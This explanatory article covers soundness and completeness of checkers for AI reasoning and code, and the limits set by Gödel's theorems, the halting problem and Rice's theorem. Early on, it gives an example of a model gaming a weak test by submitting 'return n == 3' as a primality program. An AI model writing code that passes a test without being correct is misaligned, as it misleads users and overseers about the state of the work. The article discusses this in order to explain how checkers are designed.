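# Soundness and completeness in checkers of AI reasoning, and the limits set by Gödel's theorems

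## What do soundness and completeness mean for a checker of AI reasoning?

A checker of AI reasoning is a program that receives a claim from an AI system, with or without a proof, and returns a verdict on it. The claim may be a mathematical statement, a step in a longer argument, or an assertion that a piece of code does what its user asked for. Two terms from mathematical logic describe how reliable the verdicts are. A checker is *sound* if everything it accepts is true, and *complete* if it accepts everything true in its domain. For some kinds of claim, a checker can be both. It cannot be both for claims from a theory that contains basic arithmetic, by a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, so designers must choose what to give up.

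Suppose someone asks a language model for a program that tells whether a whole number is prime, and the checker tests only that the program returns "true" for 3. The model submits one line, `return n == 3`, which passes the test but returns "false" for every other prime. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to write provably correct code, uses this example to show that a suite of tests is an unsound checker. More tests do not fix this, because a program can always just list the tested inputs and their expected answers. Accepting such a program as correct is a *false acceptance*.

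A stricter checker is more likely to make the opposite error, a *false rejection*, in which it rejects a correct answer. Suppose the model writes a correct primality program, and the checker requires a proof that the program works for every input. If the checker searches for a proof and doesn't find one, it rejects the program.

Wilf and colleagues define the two properties in terms of sets. For a given problem, let R be the set of right answers and A the set of answers that the checker accepts. The checker is sound for that problem if every answer it accepts is right (A ⊆ R), and complete if it accepts every right answer (R ⊆ A). A checker is sound without qualification only if it is sound for every problem in its domain, so a single wrong acceptance makes it unsound. This is a far stricter standard than accuracy, since a checker that gives the right verdict 999 times in 1,000 may be neither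 sound nor complete.

### The vocabulary of formal proof

Both definitions depend on the word "true", and in plain English it is often unclear what would make a sentence true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy." Suppose John is a bachelor and Joe is crazy. If the sentence means that John is married and one of the other two claims holds, it is false. If it means that either the first two claims hold or Joe is crazy, it is true, so no checker can give the right verdict on a sentence this ambiguous.

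A *formal language* removes the difficulty. It has a fixed alphabet and grammar, with brackets wherever a sentence could otherwise be read in two ways, so each sentence has exactly one structure. For example, "∀x (x + 0 = x)" is a sentence in the formal language of arithmetic, read as "for every x, x plus 0 equals x".

A sentence is true or false only under an *interpretation*, or model, which specifies the objects the variables range over and what the other symbols stand for. "Some x satisfies x + x = 1" is false if x ranges over the whole numbers and true if it ranges over the fractions. When people call a sentence of arithmetic simply "true", they mean that it is true under the intended interpretation, in which the variables range over the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

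An *axiom* is a sentence accepted without proof. A *rule of inference* permits a step from sentences already obtained to a new one. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and its last line is a *theorem*. For example, a simple system for addition has the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(x) is the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Its rules allow substituting particular numbers for the variables and replacing equals by equals.

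1. 1 + 0 = 1 (from the axiom x + 0 = x)
2. 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) (from the axiom x + S(y) = S(x + y))
3. 1 + S(0) = S(1) (from line 2, replacing 1 + 0 by 1)

The last line is the theorem that 1 + 1 = 2.

An *algorithm* is a finite set of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, such as the method of long division. A set of claims is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts with the correct yes or no answer for each of them. A *theory* is a set of axioms that an algorithm can recognise, together with fixed rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes two theories of arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic has seven axioms, which cover the next-number operation, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic adds the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to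 the next, then every number has it. Induction supplies a separate axiom for each property that the language can express, so Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, but an algorithm can still recognise them.

### Where a false claim can get in

A checker that works by proof can fail to be sound at three levels: its rules, its axioms and its code.

The rules of a sound checker must never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If a checker had a rule that inferred "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q", it could certify that 6 is divisible by 4, which is false, from two true premises: if 6 is divisible by 4 then 6 is even, and 6 is even. Logicians call an argument valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. They have proved that the standard rules of classical logic derive only valid arguments, a result called the soundness theorem.

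That theorem does not protect against false axioms. If "every prime is odd" is an axiom, valid rules will derive "2 is odd" from "2 is prime". It is also not enough for the axioms to be *consistent*, which means that the theory never proves both a sentence and its negation. A theory whose only axiom is "every prime is odd" is consistent, because the axiom is true if "prime" is interpreted to mean "equal to 3", but the axiom is still false about the primes. A sound theory is always consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. This matters for AI-written proofs because a system that is free to add axioms can prove any statement by assuming it.

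The checker's code can also be wrong. Suppose it compares only the first hundred characters of a proof's last line with the claim. Even if the axioms are true and the rules are sound, the checker will accept a proof of one claim as a proof of another that starts with the same hundred characters. Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against a specification, which is an exact statement of the permitted inputs and required outputs. Verus translates the program and its specification into logical conditions, which a separate program called a solver tries to prove. They write that an accepted program meets its specification "up to the trusted computing base". This base is the software and hardware that must be taken on trust, including the translator and the solver, because no theorem about logic rules out bugs in them.

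These properties concern only the formal sentence. A checker can be sound at all three levels even if the *formalisation*, the translation from plain language, is wrong and the sentence doesn't express what the user meant.

### What "complete" can mean

The word "complete" is more confusing than "sound", because logicians apply it to logics and theories as well as to checkers. Gödel proved that first-order logic is complete in one sense and that many theories of arithmetic are incomplete in another.

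Gödel's completeness theorem is about first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some", in which "every" and "some" range over objects and not over properties of objects. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann set out axioms and rules for this logic in a 1928 textbook, and asked whether every formula that is correct whatever the objects may be can be derived from them. Gödel proved in his 1929 doctoral thesis that it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) states the result as "Every valid logical expression is provable", where a valid expression is one that is true in every interpretation. Gödel also proved that if a sentence is true in every interpretation that makes a given set of axioms true, then it can be proved from those axioms.

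A theory is *negation-complete* if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. This is a different requirement, and first-order logic by itself doesn't meet it. For example, "there are at least two objects" is true in some interpretations and false in others, so pure logic rightly neither proves nor refutes it. Negation-completeness is a reasonable goal only for a theory with a definite subject, such as the whole numbers, whose axioms are meant to settle the questions about that subject.

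The user of a checker cares about completeness as defined at the start, meaning that the checker accepts every true claim in its domain. Whether it does depends on both the theory behind the checker and how well the program finds proofs.

Gödel's 1931 theorem, in its modern form with a 1936 improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, shows that no consistent theory that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is negation-complete. Any such theory leaves some sentence *undecided*, neither proved nor refuted. Robinson arithmetic contains enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply. Under the intended interpretation, the undecided sentence is either true or false, so either it or its negation is a truth that the theory does not prove. A checker that accepts only what the theory proves will never accept that truth.

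The two theorems are compatible, and the completeness theorem of 1929 helps explain the incompleteness theorem. A sentence of the kind Gödel constructed for Peano arithmetic is true of the ordinary numbers but cannot be proved from the axioms. Its negation can therefore be added to the axioms without producing a contradiction. By the completeness theorem, any set of axioms that leads to no contradiction is true in some interpretation, so there is an interpretation in which all the axioms of Peano arithmetic hold and Gödel's sentence is false. This means the sentence does not follow from the axioms, and the completeness theorem guarantees proofs only for sentences that do.

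That interpretation must include objects other than the ordinary numbers. Logicians call such interpretations non-standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel shows how to get one. The construction adds a new symbol c to Peano arithmetic, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on without end. Any finite set of these axioms is true if c stands for a large enough ordinary number, and a proof uses only finitely many axioms, so no proof of a contradiction exists. By the completeness theorem, the whole collection therefore has an interpretation, and in it c is larger than every ordinary number. Because the axioms of arithmetic don't exclude such objects, a sentence could be true of the ordinary numbers without following from the axioms.

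### Checking a proof and deciding a claim

A checker's work is much easier if the AI system supplies a proof. The checker then tests whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. An algorithm can recognise the axioms and verify each use of a rule, and the proof has finitely many lines, so the check always ends with a definite answer, though it may take a long time if the proof is enormous. A checker can therefore be both sound and complete for the question "is this a correct proof in this theory?", and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out.

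When a checker rejects a proof, the AI system has not justified its claim, but the claim may still be true. For example, if line 2 were deleted from the specimen proof above, a checker would rightly reject what remains because line 3 depends on line 2, even though one plus one is still two.

If a claim comes without a proof, the checker has to find one itself. A crude method is to generate every possible string of symbols in order of length and test whether each one is a proof of the claim. If the claim is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof, but if it isn't, the search never ends, and the checker can't tell at any stage whether the claim has no proof or just has one longer than anything tried so far. Logicians call the set of theorems *semi-decidable* because an algorithm can confirm every member but may never return a "no" for a non-member. Better search methods can find proofs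 faster, but whether any method can also reliably return "no" for every non-theorem depends on the theory.

Many practical checkers fall between these two cases. One of the programs that Wilf and colleagues reproduce finds the largest element of a list by going through the list and storing the largest value so far. Two annotations state that, at every stage, no element examined so far exceeds the stored value and the stored value is among the elements examined. These annotations do nothing when the program runs. They are part of a proof, and Verus fills in the rest. Without them, the program would still return the largest element, but Verus would reject it because it could not connect what happens inside the loop with what the specification requires at the end. The paper therefore describes annotation as a way of turning a correct program that the checker rejects into one that it accepts.

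### Why designers usually put soundness first

Either property is trivial to obtain without the other. A checker that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts a false claim, and one that accepts everything is complete. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer gives the example of a bank that could stop all credit-card fraud by refusing every transaction. Similarly, an inconsistent theory is negation-complete but worthless, because the standard rules derive every sentence from a contradiction. Soundness alone therefore doesn't show that a checker is useful. Its makers should also report its *recall*, the share of correct claims it accepts, which is zero for a checker that rejects everything.

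When designers cannot fully achieve both properties, most protect soundness and accept some incompleteness. Meyer recommends this for program analysis tools because a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. Another reason to favour soundness in AI reasoning is that other work builds on accepted claims. A false lemma supports further false theorems, and nobody rechecks it because the checker has already passed it. After a false rejection, the AI system can try again with a longer proof or a better annotation.

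In Wilf and colleagues' training method, one model proposes specifications and another writes programs to meet them. Verus checks the programs, and the second model trains on the accepted ones before the next round begins, so any program accepted by mistake would go straight into the training data. Wilf and colleagues also ran the loop without checking the solutions, so that the model trained on everything it wrote, which amounts to using a checker that accepts everything. On the largest of their three benchmarks, the single-attempt success rate fell from 65.6% to 31.8%, and it also fell by more than half on the other two. This is good evidence that a filter matters, but weaker evidence that soundness itself does, because the comparison is with no filter at all. A checker that made an occasional mistake might have done nearly as well as Verus.

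The argument for putting soundness first also assumes that false rejections do little harm, which is sometimes untrue. Wilf and colleagues chose a training method that learns only from accepted programs. They avoided methods that also push a model away from low-scoring answers, because Verus rejects some correct programs and the model could be penalized for writing them. False rejections can also drive away human users. Meyer's rule from experience is that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people who have to dig through spurious warnings stop using the tool.

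Completeness can matter more than soundness in a search for bugs. Suppose an AI system reads code and reports security holes, and a checker passes a report to the engineers only if it accepts the claim that the fault is real. Accepting a false report wastes an engineer's afternoon, but rejecting a true one leaves the hole open until an attacker finds it. A sensible designer would therefore put completeness first and tolerate many false acceptances.

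In both settings, the designer most wants to avoid missing a fault. Whether a missed fault counts as unsoundness or incompleteness depends on which claim the checker is accepting. Meyer's example is dead code, meaning parts of a program that never run. Suppose an analyser wrongly reports that some live code is dead. If its job is to warn programmers about bad style, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete by his definitions. If a compiler uses the same report to delete the code, the analyser is unsound, because the deletion breaks a working program. Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens writes in his lecture slides *From Soundiness to Soundness* that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". If a verifier certifies only fault-free programs, it refuses to certify every faulty one, so treating each refusal as a bug report catches every faulty program. It will also produce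 bug reports about correct programs that the verifier merely failed to prove, unless the checker has some verdict other than yes and no.

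## Why can no sound checker settle every claim in a rich theory?

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if the theory behind a sound checker is rich enough to contain basic arithmetic, some true claims have no proof in that theory. A verifier may therefore fail to prove that a correct program is correct, no matter how long or how well it searches. In other cases, it may only need more time or a better way of searching for proofs.

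### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem applies to any theory that meets three conditions:

1. An algorithm can recognise the theory's axioms.
2. The theory contains at least Robinson arithmetic.
3. The theory is consistent.

Every such theory leaves some sentence undecided, including theories that aren't about numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a theory qualifies if we can translate the sentences of Robinson arithmetic into its language so that theorems of the arithmetic become theorems of the theory. Set theory qualifies because particular sets can serve as 0, 1, 2 and so on.

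The theorem fails if any of the conditions is missing. A system that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is sound and negation-complete, but no algorithm can tell which sentences are its axioms, so no program could check a proof in it. A theory without multiplication may have too little arithmetic. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the theory of whole numbers with addition alone is negation-complete. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it leaves none undecided.

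### No program decides halting

The easiest proof of the theorem for sound theories uses a question about computer programs. A program halts if its run ends after finitely many steps. The halting problem is to write one program that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether that program halts on that input. Alan Turing published a proof in 1936 that this is impossible. In modern terms, the proof is as follows.

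1. Suppose that someone has written such a program, `halts(p, x)`. It returns `True` if the program with text `p` halts on input `x`, returns `False` if it doesn't, and never fails to answer.
2. The text of a program is a piece of data, so one program can take another's text as input. Use `halts` to write this program:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
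```

3. Given a text `p`, `contrary` calls `halts` to find out whether `p` halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is `True`, `contrary` loops for ever. If it is `False`, `contrary` ends at once.
4. Now run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns `True` for this case, `contrary` loops for ever, so the answer was wrong. If `halts` returns `False`, `contrary` ends, so the answer was wrong again.

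`halts` gives a wrong answer about `contrary` whatever it returns, so no program can do what step 1 supposes. This is true whether `halts` simulates the program it is given, analyses its text, runs a neural network or uses any other method.

The halting problem remains undecidable for programs that take no input. For any program and input, one can write an input-free program that stores the input and then runs the original program on it. A method that decided halting for all input-free programs would therefore decide it for every program and input. From here on, "p halts" means that p, a program without input, halts.

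### From halting to incompleteness

Next, we turn "p halts" into a sentence of arithmetic. A run of p is a list of snapshots, each recording the memory's contents and the next instruction. We can encode each snapshot as a number, and the whole list as a single number. Then "p halts" becomes the claim that some number encodes a list in which the first snapshot is p's starting position, every later snapshot follows from the one before by p's instructions, and the last is a position where p stops. Addition and multiplication are enough to write this as a formula.

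Suppose now that a sound theory T proved or refuted every sentence of the form "p halts". Then the following procedure would decide halting:

1. Search for proofs in T by trying every string of symbols in turn.
2. Stop on reaching a proof of "p halts" or a proof of "p does not halt".
3. Answer "yes" or "no" accordingly.

If T decided every sentence of the form "p halts", the procedure would always end, because T would prove either the sentence or its negation. Its answer would always be right, because T is sound. But no program can decide, for every program p, whether p halts, so T must leave at least one of these sentences undecided.

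This argument also covers checkers that don't use axioms and proofs. If a checker of any design, such as a trained neural network, accepted every true claim of the forms "p halts" and "p never halts" and no false ones, it could be used to decide halting. For any program p, someone could run the checker on both claims side by side and wait until it accepted one. No program can decide halting for every p, so no such checker exists. The same limit applies to a more capable AI model used as the checker, as long as it runs as a program.

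The proof shows that an undecided sentence exists, but doesn't produce one. *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, a page from bbchallenge, a project that studies very small programs, constructs one. Let M be a program that lists the theorems of T and stops if it reaches the sentence F, which is "M never stops". (M can compute F because a program can contain a description of its own text.) If F were false, M would stop. But M stops only if T proves F, and T proves only truths, so F would be true. F is therefore true, so M never stops, which means that T doesn't prove F.

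### Gödel's own proof

Gödel published his theorem five years before Turing's paper, and he had no general definition of a program to work with. He used numbers as names for formulas, so that one formula could refer to another.

One standard numbering gives each symbol a number and each position in a formula a prime. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method turns a whole proof into a number.

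A calculation can then determine whether the number n encodes a proof of the formula numbered m, and any theory that contains Robinson arithmetic can reproduce that calculation. If n encodes such a proof, T proves that it does, and if not, T proves that it doesn't. Gödel's provability predicate expresses that some number encodes a proof of the formula numbered m. If the formula has a proof in T, T also proves that it has one, but if it has none, T may be unable to prove that it has none.

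Gödel then needed a sentence that is true exactly if it has no proof. Some formulas contain a variable x in the place of a number. Take such a formula, with the number n, and put n itself in the place of x. Call the result the self-application of n. Now consider the formula "no number encodes a proof of the self-application of x". It is a formula of arithmetic that contains x, so it has a number, say b. Let G be what results from putting b in the place of x:

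"No number encodes a proof of the self-application of b."

The self-application of b is the formula numbered b with b substituted for x, and this formula is G. So G is true if and only if T has no proof of G.

If a sound theory proved G, then G would have a proof and so would be false, but a sound theory proves nothing false. So the theory doesn't prove G. That makes G true and its negation false, so the theory doesn't prove the negation either.

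G is the statement that no whole number has a certain property, which anyone can test for by calculation. The construction guarantees only that G and the claim that G is unprovable have the same truth value. Popular accounts often describe G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into that description.

### From soundness to consistency

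The argument above assumes that T is sound, but it is enough to assume that T is consistent. Suppose T proves G, and let n be the number that encodes the proof. T can carry out the calculation showing that n encodes a proof of G, so it also proves "some number encodes a proof of G", which is equivalent to the negation of G. T is then inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Showing that T doesn't prove the negation of G is harder. If it did, it would prove "some number encodes a proof of G". But if T is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and T can verify this for each number individually. T would then prove that such a number exists and also prove, of each particular number, that it isn't one. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. It can still be consistent in the ordinary sense, because a proof is finite and cannot combine infinitely many separate refutations.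 For example, Peano arithmetic with the negation of its own Gödel sentence as an extra axiom is consistent but ω-inconsistent. Gödel therefore had to assume that T is ω-consistent.

Rosser removed this assumption in 1936 by changing the sentence. His sentence R is true exactly if, for every proof of R, there is a proof of R's negation with a smaller number. Suppose a consistent theory proves R, with a proof numbered n. No number below n encodes a proof of R's negation, and the theory can verify this by checking finitely many cases. So it proves that R has a proof with no smaller-numbered proof of the negation. This contradicts R, so the theory is inconsistent after all. Suppose instead that the theory proves R's negation, with a proof numbered m. No number from 0 to m encodes a proof of R, and the theory can verify that too. So it proves that any proof of R would have a number above m, and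 that the negation would then have a smaller-numbered proof, namely m. The theory therefore proves R as well and is inconsistent. A designer who allows false axioms still cannot get negation-completeness unless the theory is inconsistent.

### Faults have proofs, but their absence may not

If a program p halts, its run is finite, and even Robinson arithmetic can prove that p halts by checking the run step by step. A theory that contains Robinson arithmetic therefore proves "p halts" whenever it is true. So if the theory leaves "p halts" undecided, p never halts, and the theory can't prove that it never does.

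The same holds for any rule that a program can check on a finite run. For example, the claim might be that an AI coding agent never writes a file outside its working folder, whatever instructions it receives. If some series of instructions makes the agent break this rule, that series and a record of the run prove it, and a checker can confirm the proof by replaying the run. If the agent never breaks the rule, no single replay can show this, because there are infinitely many series of instructions. There may be a general proof, for example if the code tests the destination before every write. But some programs that never break the rule have no such proof in the theory the checker uses.

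Many safety claims are claims that no run of a system breaks a rule, such as that a controller never opens two valves at once, a server never releases a private key, or an agent never gets out of its sandbox. A theory with basic arithmetic can prove that a system breaks such a rule whenever that is true, but it can't always prove that a system never breaks the rule, even when that is true.

A consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic never proves "p never halts" when p does halt, since it would also prove that p halts. Designers who rely on proofs that no run breaks a rule can therefore rule out false theorems of this kind if the theory is consistent, even if some of its other axioms are false. But a consistent theory can still prove false claims that something will happen. Peano arithmetic with the negation of its Gödel sentence added is consistent, but it proves that a program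 searching Peano arithmetic for a proof of that sentence will halt, when in fact the program runs forever.

Proving that a theory cannot decide a claim can also settle whether the claim is true. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Peano arithmetic can prove this by a finite check of all the pairs of smaller primes. So a proof that Peano arithmetic cannot decide the conjecture would show that the conjecture is true.

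Some claims about programs don't fit this pattern, such as "the server eventually answers every request." Watching the server for a finite time can't prove or refute this claim, because a waiting request may still be answered and a later one may never be. A theory can therefore fail to prove claims of this kind that are true, and fail to refute ones that are false.

### Rice's theorem

In a 1953 paper, Henry Gordon Rice proved that undecidability extends beyond halting to other properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it returns for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

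No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program correctly tests all whole numbers for primality. Let q be a program that does. Given any program p that takes no input, write a program r that first runs p, ignores the result, and then runs q on r's own input. If p halts, r gives the same answers as q, so it is a correct primality program. If p never halts, r never answers, so it is not. An algorithm that could decide whether r is correct would therefore also decide whether p halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

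The same construction works for any behavioural property that some program q has and a program that never answers lacks. If a program that never answers has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead. Computer scientists call this method reduction. It combines a decider for the new problem with a translation from the old problem into the new one, which gives a decider for the old problem. A course at ISR 2026 (2026) teaches all its undecidability proofs this way, using Rocq, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. The course draws on a library of such proofs, all of which trace back to the halting problem for Turing machines.

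Rice's theorem also has a counterpart for provability. Suppose some programs meet an exact specification of what a program should return and others don't. If a sound theory could prove or refute "this program meets the specification" for every program, we could decide which programs meet it by listing the theory's proofs, which Rice's theorem rules out. So for every such specification, there are programs for which the theory can neither prove nor refute this claim.

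The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. Nor does it cover whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, which anyone can check by running it. It rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so nearly every program people write could still have a short proof.

### Sentences that particular theories leave undecided

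Gödel's sentence is of interest only for the proof he built it for. Mathematicians have since found undecided sentences that they care about for other reasons.

Goodstein's theorem is an example for Peano arithmetic. A Goodstein sequence starts with any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, and their exponents, also written in powers of 2. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1. That result is written in powers of 3 in the same way, then every 3 is replaced with 4 and 1 is subtracted, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and climbs to enormous values. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The number of steps this takes starting from 4 has more than 120 million digits.

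His proof uses infinite ordinal numbers, which continue the counting order beyond all the whole numbers. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem. Peano arithmetic does prove that the sequence reaches 0 for each starting number, because the finite sequence is itself a proof, but it has no single proof that covers all starting numbers. In programming terms, a certain short program halts on every input, and Peano arithmetic proves this for each input separately but not in general.

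Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the standard set of axioms for mathematics, does prove Goodstein's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. The best-known sentence it leaves undecided is the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off one to one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. Assuming ZFC is consistent, Gödel showed in the late 1930s that it doesn't refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it doesn't prove it.

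The continuum hypothesis is not typical of the undecided claims that a checker of programs will meet, because it concerns arbitrary infinite sets and some mathematicians doubt that it is definitely true or false. A program either halts or doesn't, so the claim that it halts is definitely true or false even when the theory can neither prove nor refute it.

Researchers have looked for the smallest program of this kind, written as a Turing machine and measured by its number of states. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and has a fixed number of states. A table specifies, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page that enthusiasts and researchers maintain, the smallest known machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle had 215 states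 as of early November 2026. It uses two symbols, so its table has 430 entries. Vladimir Reshetnikov announced it on 21 October 2026.

A machine can go through the possible proofs in ZFC set theory and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove that it does. Such a proof would establish ZFC's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. If ZFC is also sound, it can't prove that the machine halts either, because that is false.

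The first explicit machine, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built in 2016, had 7,910 states. Andrew Wade had reduced the number to 432 by August 2025, and between 11 and 21 October 2026 the record fell four times, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. The people who found the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT.

Part of the saving comes from searching a simpler theory than ZFC. Wade's machine leaves out the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which among other things prevents a set from being a member of itself. Ligocki and House, who commented on these records, explain why this works. If ZFC contained a contradiction, one could translate every line of its derivation into a statement about a restricted collection of sets. The smaller theory proves the translated axioms, so the translated derivation would give a contradiction in the smaller theory. A machine that searches the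 smaller theory therefore halts exactly if ZFC is inconsistent. The theory behind the 230-state machine goes further. It seems to have just one axiom scheme, meaning one pattern that generates all its axioms, as theHigherGeometer (2026) remarked on the social network Mathstodon.

A small error in such a machine would invalidate the result, and Ligocki cautioned that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally verified any of the machines down to 432 states. BusyBeaverWiki lists formal verifications in Rocq for the machines with 254, 230 and 215 states, so the current record is better supported than the one that stood a year earlier.

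The true threshold may be far lower than 215. Researchers have settled the behaviour of every machine with up to five states, and BusyBeaverWiki reports that the proof uses no technique beyond ordinary set theory, so the smallest undecided machine has at least six. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asks whether ZFC already fails at 20 states. For comparison, a member of the Lean community (2024) reported that 25 states are enough for a machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Researchers built the record machines to search for contradictions, so the records show how small an undecided program can be, but not how often ordinary programs are undecided.

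### Why new axioms do not close the gap

Any truth that one theory can't prove can be proved in another. If T leaves the true sentence G undecided, a designer can add G as an axiom, and the enlarged theory then proves it in one line. But an algorithm can still recognise the axioms, the theory still contains Robinson arithmetic, and if T was sound, the enlarged theory is sound too. The incompleteness theorem therefore applies again and yields a new undecided sentence, and the same happens if that sentence is added as an axiom. Even adding infinitely many true axioms leaves some sentence undecided if an algorithm can recognise them, and if no algorithm can, the checker can't use them.

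Adding axioms also puts soundness at risk. A designer who trusts T has good reason to trust G, because G is true if T is sound, but has no such reason to trust most undecided claims. Suppose the designer suspects that T leaves "p halts" undecided, and adds either that claim or its negation as an axiom. If p halts, the axiom "p never halts" makes the theory inconsistent, and the checker can then certify any claim. If p never halts, the axiom "p halts" may leave the theory consistent but makes it unsound.

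Adding one well-chosen axiom can let a checker settle many more claims, but not all of them. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. Given the true value of BB(215), one could determine whether each 215-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. That would settle whether ZFC is consistent. But ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(215), and a checker that had this value as an axiom would still fail on some larger machines.

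The same happens when set theorists add axioms to ZFC to prove more. Some of the strongest of these axioms assert that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. In February 2026 Matthew House constructed a 493-state machine whose halting remains undecided in ZFC even with one of these axioms added.

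## Where can a checker be both sound and complete, and what stops it elsewhere?

A checker can be both sound and complete if the claims it checks come from a language too weak to describe what an arbitrary program does. Propositional logic, whole-number arithmetic with addition only, and the arithmetic of the real numbers are all weak enough. In richer languages, a checker sometimes fails because no proof exists, but it can also fail because the shortest proof is too long or because its search misses a short one.

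### Languages that an algorithm can decide

Propositional logic builds claims from simple statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A checker can settle any such claim by trying every combination of true and false. "If P and Q, then P" contains two simple statements, so there are four combinations, and the claim is true in all of them. With n simple statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the work grows quickly, but the checker always finishes with the right answer.

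Presburger's theory of whole numbers with addition is also decidable. Its formulas can contain 3a, which is short for a + a + a, but not the product of two variables. The decision method removes the *quantifiers* ("every" and "some") one at a time, replacing each condition with an equivalent one that no longer mentions the quantified variable. When no variables are left, the checker can determine whether the statement is true by calculation.

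The claim that every whole number from 8 upwards is a sum of 3s and 5s means that for every whole number n ≥ 8 there are whole numbers a, b ≥ 0 such that n = 3a + 5b.

1. Remove a. A suitable a exists exactly if n − 5b is at least 0 and divisible by 3.
2. Remove b. If some b of 3 or more passes that test, b − 3 passes it too, because n − 5b only grows by 15. So it is enough to try 0, 1 and 2. The condition becomes "n is divisible by 3, or n ≥ 5 and n − 5 is divisible by 3, or n ≥ 10 and n − 10 is divisible by 3".
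3. Remove n. From 10 upwards, n is large enough for all three alternatives, so only its remainder on division by 3 matters, and each possible remainder satisfies one of them. That leaves 8 and 9. The number 8 passes because 8 − 5 = 3, and 9 passes because it is divisible by 3.

The method shows that the claim is true. If the claim had started from 7, the method would have refuted it, because neither 7 nor 7 − 5 is divisible by 3 and 7 is less than 10. Program verifiers have to prove many claims in this language, such as that a position in a list stays within the list when a loop adds 1 to the position.

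In 1948, Alfred Tarski published a proof that the real numbers are decidable even with multiplication. His method removes quantifiers. For example, it turns "some x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" into "b² is at least 4c", which anyone can test for given b and c. A checker can therefore settle any claim about polynomial equations and inequalities over the reals.

### What multiplication does to the whole numbers

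Multiplication does not make the theory of the real numbers undecidable, because no formula about one real number x, built from addition, multiplication and comparison, is true of exactly the whole numbers. Any such formula is true only on finitely many intervals and isolated points. The language therefore can't be used to count the steps of a program. Adding the sine function makes the theory undecidable, because sin x = 0 exactly when x is a whole multiple of π, which lets formulas pick out the whole numbers.

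A formula about one whole number is equally limited if it uses only addition, because beyond some point its truth depends only on the number's remainder after division by some fixed number, as in the example above. Such a formula can't define the square numbers, since the gaps between them keep growing. Adding squaring to the language would also give it multiplication, because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². With multiplication, a formula can encode a program's whole run as a single number, as in the proof of incompleteness. An algorithm that decided every sentence of this language could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

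Restricting the sentences to single equations does not restore decidability. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution. A search that tries numbers in turn will eventually find a solution if one exists, but will run forever if there is none.

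### First-order logic: a reliable yes without a reliable no

A checker that tries all possible proofs in first-order logic is both sound and complete. It accepts only valid formulas, and by Gödel's completeness theorem it will eventually accept every valid one. But if a formula isn't valid, the search may never end.

Searching for counterexamples at the same time helps only in some cases. It doesn't help, for example, with this formula about a relation "<": if a < b and b < c always imply a < c, and every a has some b with a < b, then some a has a < a. The formula has no proof, because it is false for the ordinary whole numbers. It also has no finite counterexample, because a chain of ever "greater" objects drawn from a finite collection must eventually repeat one. A checker that searches for proofs and finite counterexamples in parallel will therefore find neither.

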